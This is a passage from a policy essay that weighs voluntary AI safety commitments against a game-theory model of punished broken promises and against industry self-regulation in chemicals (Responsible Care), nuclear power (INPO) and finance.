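Their alternative is to let two teams agree in advance to be careful, and to punish only a team that agrees and then breaks its word. The other team can do the punishing, at some cost to its own speed, or an outside institution can. When the teams do it themselves, they have five possible strategies:

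- Refuse to commit, and race carelessly.
- Refuse to commit, but take precautions anyway.
- Commit, then cheat.
- Commit and keep the promise if the other team commits too, but never punish a cheat. Otherwise race carelessly.
- Commit and keep the promise if the other team commits too, and punish it if it cheats. Otherwise race carelessly.

When the chance of disaster is low, teams that race openly take over because nobody punishes them. In the lower part of the middle range, the fifth strategy wins because it punishes cheats and races against teams that refuse to commit, so those teams cannot take advantage of a careful opponent. At higher risks, most teams take precautions without any agreement. Punishing only broken promises can therefore beat punishing everyone, because it leaves low-risk innovation alone and nobody needs to know the risk in advance. The results are similar when an institution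 punishes the cheats. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

Despite its title, the paper models promises backed by penalties. Teams can stay out of the agreement, but those that join and cheat are penalised. The White House accord has no such penalty. The closest real equivalent is probably American law on deceptive practices. California's law is further from the model because it requires large developers to publish a framework, whereas joining the agreement is optional.

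The model also gives some support to the clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic relax their safeguards if a rival is careless, because a company using the winning strategy in the middle range never stays careful alone. However, that strategy also involves punishing rivals that break their promises, and neither company's framework provides a way to do that.

Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI, most seriously that a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. When the chance of disaster is 20%, two careless teams earn about 62 a round each and two careful ones 51, so carelessness is better for both teams in the model. If a disaster also did as much harm to outsiders as the prize is worth, the expected harm would be about 30 a round, more than the roughly 21 that the two teams jointly gain by racing. A biological attack could do far more harm than that, so the range in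 which society should tolerate racing is probably much narrower than in the model.

The model also assumes that teams can see whether a rival is taking precautions and that punishment slows a cheating team during the race. But a developer can hide a skipped test, and a fine may arrive years after the developer has won the market. The model further assumes that each team follows one strategy throughout and that the prize is far larger than the income earned along the way. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more than two teams. However, they chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and did not measure them in any industry, so the model shows how a penalty for broken promises could work but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

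### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry made a promise with almost no penalty for breaking it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

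*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Companies set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much, so in principle a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the industry association had never expelled a company for falling short. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks have much in common with this program.

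King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution by using the federal register of toxic emissions, which covers plants whether or not their owners belonged to the association. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in the simpler version of the analysis they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

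Dirtier companies may have joined because they needed the help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they use Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but would not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute more than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a plausible cause. On average, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members.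 Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even at the lower estimate the savings would be $180 million a year. The study counted only serious accidents, which the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define as killing at least one person or putting three in hospital.

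The deterrence condition may explain why a single programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion is impossible to hide, destroys the company's equipment and injures its staff, so the company gains little by ignoring advice on how to prevent one. Extra pollution, however, saves the company money and mostly harms its neighbours, who may never notice. Advice and peer pressure may be enough when a company already wants the result, but they are much less effective when it would rather avoid the cost.

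AI risks probably divide in a similar way. Voluntary sharing of good practice should work well for stopping agents from deleting customers' files, which every developer already wants to prevent. It should do less to spread an expensive safeguard that slightly reduces the chance of a biological attack.

### What outside certification added

The chemical association eventually accepted that self-assessment was not working. It introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). When campaigners surveyed members' plants two years later, only a quarter were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public. From 2005 the association made every member obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

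Certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, although it should have raised p, the chance of detection. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

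One possible reason is that the auditors certified a company's management practices, so a plant could have excellent procedures and still pollute heavily. Another is that raising p achieves little if F and R stay small. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that other chemical companies may have caught up with the members, or that safety was already in every company's interest. The studies don't establish which explanation is right, and there may have been an effect too small for them to detect.

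These results give reason to doubt that the White House accord will change companies' behaviour, because its audits of company controls are closer to certifying management practices than to measuring harm. An AI audit would be more likely to change behaviour if it tested the models themselves and if a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a delayed release.

The comparison between chemicals and AI is weaker in two respects. First, Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, while the Frontier Model Forum's members have the better records on the 2023 pledges, so membership may do less to hide poor performers. Second, economists could judge Responsible Care only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI has no comparable public register of incidents or near misses, so outsiders could take much longer to find out if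 voluntary commitments were failing in the same way.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry that seems to have policed itself well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They understood that another accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry, a shared risk reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's book on the subject, *Hostages of Each Other*.

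INPO's main work is inspection. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the institute as a possible model for the oil industry and described the process:

1. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection.
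2. The team spends two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks there, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report.
3. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 means serious problems and triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain it on the spot.

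The companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with top INPO grades. No company had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer how it would replace the inspections and would probably risk losing its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up this system. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, noted that INPO had no legal authority over its members. The NRC ran its own inspections, could fine companies and did not rely on INPO's findings, though its inspectors at each plant had to read them.

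The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two bodies could work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. In terms of the deterrence condition, INPO raised p, and the NRC imposed an F too large to ignore.

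The industry's record did improve. By the time of the oil spill, the National Commission reported, automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen considerably and a measure of radiation accidents was a sixth of its 1980s level. But every nuclear company joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with nonmembers, as they could for Responsible Care. Stricter regulation and better equipment may explain some of the improvement.

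Secrecy is the main drawback. INPO argued that publishing its reports would make companies defensive and less willing to admit problems, which is plausible. But GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public warning because INPO had already alerted the industry privately, so the public did not learn of the danger. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its warnings anyway.

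### Could AI developers do the same?

AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO, including few companies and the prospect of rare but catastrophic accidents. Engineers from several laboratories could probably judge a rival's monitoring system better than most government inspectors.

But AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear companies did. A nuclear company in Ohio lost nothing when an engineer from Georgia spent two weeks in its control room, because regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn how to build a better product. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar objections to an INPO for oil, citing trade secrets and competition law. Permanent inspectors who could not return to a developer for several years would reduce the risk to trade secrets, but INPO's peer inspectors were useful partly because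 they still worked at nuclear plants.

Frontier models also change much faster than reactors. An inspection every two years would miss several generations, so an AI version would need staff at each company almost continuously. That would be expensive. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, compared with the Frontier Model Forum's budget of $3 million in 2025.

An industry standards body would also need to stay out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute both set safety standards for oil drilling and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every company could already meet. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could easily have the same problem if its founders use it to argue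 against new laws.

The largest gap is the lack of a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because no reactor may operate without its licence. An AI inspectorate might have similar backing from the European Commission, but not from any American agency. Experience in finance suggests that such backing matters. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

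Insurance would not fill the gap by itself. The nuclear insurer pays for damage to the plants, so it loses money when a site is badly run. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer's own data centres would be unharmed, and an insurer would have to pay only if the developer were liable to the victims. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, argue that insurers cannot price AI risks until governments settle who is liable. They favour a system of private testers licensed by government. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would start by presuming that a developer that had submitted to such testing had taken reasonable care. This would reward good conduct as well as punishing bad conduct, but it could also protect a developer whose tester had missed something important, so much would depend on how strictly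 the state licensed the testers.

INPO now faces a problem with newcomers that AI developers would recognise. *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new types of reactor, many of them start-ups, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Peer pressure worked on companies that had lived through Three Mile Island and expected to share the blame for the next accident, but it may have little effect on a newcomer that lacks that experience and is in a hurry to launch.
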